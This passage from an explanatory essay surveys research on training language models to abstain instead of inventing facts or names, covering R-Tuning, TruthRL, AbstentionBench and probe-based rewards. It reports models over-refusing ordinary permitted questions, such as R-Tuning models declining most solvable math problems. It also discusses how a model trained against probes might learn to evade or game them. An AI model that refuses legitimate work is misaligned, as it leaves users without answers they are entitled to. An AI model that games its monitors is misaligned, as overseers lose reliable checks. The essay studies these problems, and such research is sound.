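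Another version of R-Tuning replaces the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or "It is impossible to know". This removes the guess but can create a different false statement. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the model replied "It is not known", although he was born in Miami. The model lacked the information, but the training phrases had taught it to say that nobody had it. "It is not known when the Reconciliation Office opened" would be worse, since it suggests that somebody had tried to find out.

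The training also made the model refuse too often. With the replacement version, LLaMA-7B refused 99.5% of the questions about made-up concepts. But on factual questions from subject areas outside its training, it answered only 28%, and 70% of those answers were correct. That is about 20% of all the questions, compared with 43% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it answered roughly one question in ten. A model that refuses this often will refuse a question about Leogoteo whether or not it detects that the name is unfamiliar. Matching questions about obscure real animals would have shown whether it could tell unfamiliar names from real ones, but the made-up set had none.

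Meta used a related procedure for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a recipe that begins with text the model has already seen. For a real field office in a small county town, it would work like this:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining text. Suppose it says that the office opened in 1962.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage, such as "When did the office open?"
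3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times. Suppose it says 1958, 1971 and 1965.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether the answers are informative. The passage shows whether they are correct.
5. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal and use it as the training answer.

No passage mentions the Reconciliation Office, so the recipe's first step can't be applied to it. The recipe therefore never produces a refusal about a nonexistent thing, and the model has to generalise from obscure real ones. This may work fairly well, since Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest fabrication rate of the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full PhantomBench. But the larger Llama 3.3 70B fabricated much more often on their smaller sample, and other parts of the training may explain the 8B model's low rate.

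No passage describes an office that does not exist, but a developer could write a question by hand asking when it opened. Any date the model gave would be wrong, so the developer would not need a passage to check the answer. The developer would still have to word the refusal carefully, because "I don't know when that office opened" would teach the model to treat the office as real.

The recipe also treats the passage as true. If the pretraining text included the bixonimania papers, a model that accurately repeated their claims would pass the test, and the recipe would not produce a refusal. The Llama report acknowledges that pretraining data is sometimes wrong.

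### How true answers can teach fabrication

Both methods avoid rewarding a model for stating facts it doesn't have. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) say in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that this matters even if every training answer is true. They suggest that when a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, it learns what such answers usually look like, and gives an answer of that kind when asked another unfamiliar question.

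To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The training answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with trivia. When they changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, the model's use of that reply no longer depended on familiarity. Training therefore needs to pair refusals with unfamiliar questions.

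If someone writing sample answers looks up an obscure agency and describes it accurately, the answer is true, but it may teach a model that doesn't recognise the agency to describe unfamiliar agencies in confident detail. The model would then describe the Reconciliation Office in the same way.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of unknown facts in the data used to fine-tune Google's PaLM 2-S. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it got more questions wrong about other facts. With half the facts unknown, accuracy on test questions peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% once the model had learned the whole training set.

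A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it.

When Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers for the unknown facts to "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 36 correct answers instead of 43, but only 22 wrong ones instead of 57. Longer training also stopped reducing the accuracy of the answers it gave. All the questions were about real things, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do with an invented name.

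In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) conclude that new facts cause errors by interfering with stored facts about similar names. Gekhman and colleagues had earlier thought the model was learning a habit of answering without support. The follow-up tested models that were taught facts about invented places. When the names resembled real ones, as "Bergadena" does, learning that the places were in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", even a million new facts caused almost no errors. A general habit of answering should have done similar damage in both cases.

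Ordinary fine-tuning on real facts that a small Qwen model did not know lowered its accuracy on facts it had known before by about 15 percentage points. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

These results don't rule out Kang's account. Kaplan and colleagues studied errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could never answer. A question about the Reconciliation Office is much more like the second kind.

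### A reward of zero for abstaining

A list of a model's knowledge gaps goes out of date as training changes the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current replies. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues had argued for penalising errors in tests, and *TruthRL* applies a similar rule during training.

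For each question, the model writes a group of replies. The training method compares each reply's reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Replies with a positive *advantage* $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose the model writes four replies to a question about when the small-town office opened, and three give wrong dates while one abstains. Each wrong date gets a reward of −1 and the abstention gets 0. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the abstention has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$ and each wrong date has an advantage of −0.58. If wrong answers and abstentions both scored −1, all four rewards would be equal and this group wouldn't push the model towards either.

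If three replies give the right date and one abstains, the mean reward is 0.75 and the abstention's advantage is −1.73, so training discourages abstaining. In general, an abstention's advantage is positive if its group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and negative if it has fewer.

No date for the Reconciliation Office can be correct, so abstaining would always score better than giving a date. But training can reinforce abstention only if the model abstains in at least one reply. If all four replies give a date, they all score −1 and the model learns nothing from them. This could be a serious obstacle for a model like Bielik, which hardly ever refused in Brzezinka's tests.

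The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B answering without retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement, abstention scored as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
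| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

TruthRL made the model abstain about as often as R-Tuning did but preserved many more correct answers. R-Tuning here means training the model to imitate "I don't know" on every question it had missed in all 256 attempts. TruthRL reduced correct answers by about one per 100 questions and wrong answers by about 33, compared with the model before training. Correct answers fell further for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

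The difference was even larger on school mathematics problems, which weren't in the training data. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of them and solved only 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83.0%. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Rewarding the model for abstaining worsened the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving correct ones. In a test with retrieved documents, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also reduced correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

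Wei and colleagues don't report a separate figure for made-up names in their main results, so the method's effect on invented entities remains uncertain. The reward is also the same for all three replies. To train a model to use them properly, a developer would have to score "That office doesn't exist" as wrong when the office is real.

### Reinforcement learning that weakens abstention

Much reinforcement learning uses mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. If every problem has a solution and abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer, a model cannot lower its score by guessing.

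Kang and colleagues showed this with two versions of the same model. Both received 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If $q$ is the probability of being right, answering is worth

$$2q-3(1-q)=5q-3$$

One version also lost 3 points for abstaining, so answering was better whenever $q$ was above zero. The other lost nothing for abstaining, so it should have answered only when $q$ was above 0.6. On unfamiliar questions, the first version increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. This supports the argument Kalai and colleagues made about incentives without such a comparison, though only for a small model and for rewards in training rather than scores on public benchmarks.

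Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same effect after training on about 40,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. Every prompt included an instruction for the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution, and rewarded the model for declining these. The trained model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after training on solvable problems alone. On a harder competition, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 57%.

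The same model declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. It may have, but all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so the model might also have declined ordinary factual questions, just as the R-Tuning model in Wei's study declined ordinary mathematics. The tests also did not include a separate set of made-up names.

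A flaw in the training data could add to over-refusal. Another model wrote the unanswerable problems, and two of the researchers found that about 13% of the sample they checked were not valid. If a supposedly unanswerable problem has a solution, training on it teaches the model to decline something it could have solved.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions and includes more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer directly. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy but generally didn't make them abstain more, and sometimes made them abstain less.

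Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training it to imitate sample answers and learn from preferences mostly improved abstention, but reinforcement learning on checkable problems then reduced it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may differ in size in current ones.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, yet the models fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a prompt listing situations in which to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so, so training hadn't completely removed their ability to abstain.

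Like PhantomBench, AbstentionBench contains invented names, but it uses them differently. One of its sets, ALCUNA, includes questions about fictional species. The prompt gives some biological properties, and the model should abstain if they aren't enough to answer the question. In that case, "The information doesn't say" is a good reply even if the model hasn't noticed that the species is fictional.

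### Rewarding a model with its own signals

The methods described so far need questions with known answers, or questions known to have none. A long answer about overpayment appeals may contain dozens of names, and checking each one online during training is expensive. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes to check names more cheaply.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues started with about 20,000 prompts from the dataset that Obeso and colleagues built for long answers. Gemma 3 12B answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web search. The researchers then trained probes to find doubtful claims in Gemma's text. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores formed part of the reward.

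The full system reduced hallucinated claims by 58%. The trained model accounted for 10 percentage points of this without help from the probes while answering. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from the retracted and corrected claims themselves. The same monitoring reduced hallucinated claims by about 31% in the untrained model, so much of the benefit came from monitoring rather than training.

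Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, almost the same as the original model's 63.6, so the reduction didn't come from saying less. With them, it made 59.1. About 15% of the claims that the monitor flagged were supported, but the model could maintain those. The hallucinated claims that the monitor missed were a bigger problem. It caught 56% of them, and the model properly retracted or corrected 58% of those it caught, so the process directly dealt with about a third of all hallucinated claims.

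Training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe. If the probe read the vectors of the model being trained, that model could get a higher reward by changing its vectors without improving its text. The researchers therefore had a frozen copy of the original model read the trained model's text, and ran the reward probes on that copy. They found no sign that the trained model had learned to evade the probes, but acknowledged that more training might change this.

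The frozen copy prevents only one way of getting around the probes, because the model can still learn to write text that the probes wrongly score well. For example, it might learn to give invented offices ordinary, official-sounding names instead of strange ones. If Cheang and colleagues are right that probes mainly detect missing associations, such names could score well. The evaluation might also miss this, because it used the same Gemini-based checks that had produced the training labels, so an invented office that Gemini accepted as real would pass in both the labelling and the evaluation.

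This method covers names that appear in a model's output but not in the prompt, which question-and-answer training mostly leaves out. But the 58% reduction combines invented entities with attribute errors, so the reduction for invented entities alone could be larger or smaller.

### Training on names that refer to nothing

Some experiments from 2026 train models on fictitious entities, but teach them to accept those entities as real. Kaplan and colleagues did this to study forgetting. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured what happens when models learn from confident documents about things that don't exist. The researchers asked the models whether entities were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of those two words. They then subtracted the average probability of "real" for fictional entities from the average for real ones.

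For invented entities, this difference fell from 0.938 to 0.620 after the training. The models still gave real entities a probability of about 0.95, so they must have given invented ones about 0.33, up from close to zero before training. Training on text that treats invented entities as real can therefore weaken a model's ability to distinguish them from real ones.

Developers could apply Jung and Gonen's method to a list of real Social Security offices and train the model to decline questions about the made-up names the method produces.

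"I don't recognise that office" would be a safer training answer than "That office doesn't exist", because it can be true even if the office exists. When Jung and Gonen had a model search the web for some of their made-up names, it reported that 4.6% of them existed. If the training answer always denied that the office existed, a similar share of the examples could be false. More careful screening would help, but *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* checked its invented place names against a geographical database and the web and still couldn't guarantee that none had appeared in a model's training text.

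The examples would also need to include real offices with similar names. If the model has facts about an office, the training answer should give those facts. Otherwise, it should be the same "I don't recognise that office" used for the invented ones. Without these examples, the model might learn to reject every office with a formulaic name, or only those that sound clumsy. Kaplan's results also suggest that learning to decline questions about the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office could interfere with what the model has learned about the real Austin office. But those results come from teaching models facts rather than refusals, so this risk would need its own test.

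Developers could teach a model when to say that something doesn't exist by adding search results from an agency's directory to some training prompts. If the directory is complete and the search finds no match, the model can learn to say that the agency has no such office. If the prompt doesn't include a search, the model should learn to say only that it doesn't recognise the name.

All these examples have the made-up name in the question. To discourage a model from inventing names in its answers, developers would also need questions such as "Who can help me with an overpayment notice?", and someone would have to check every office, form and helpline the model mentions.
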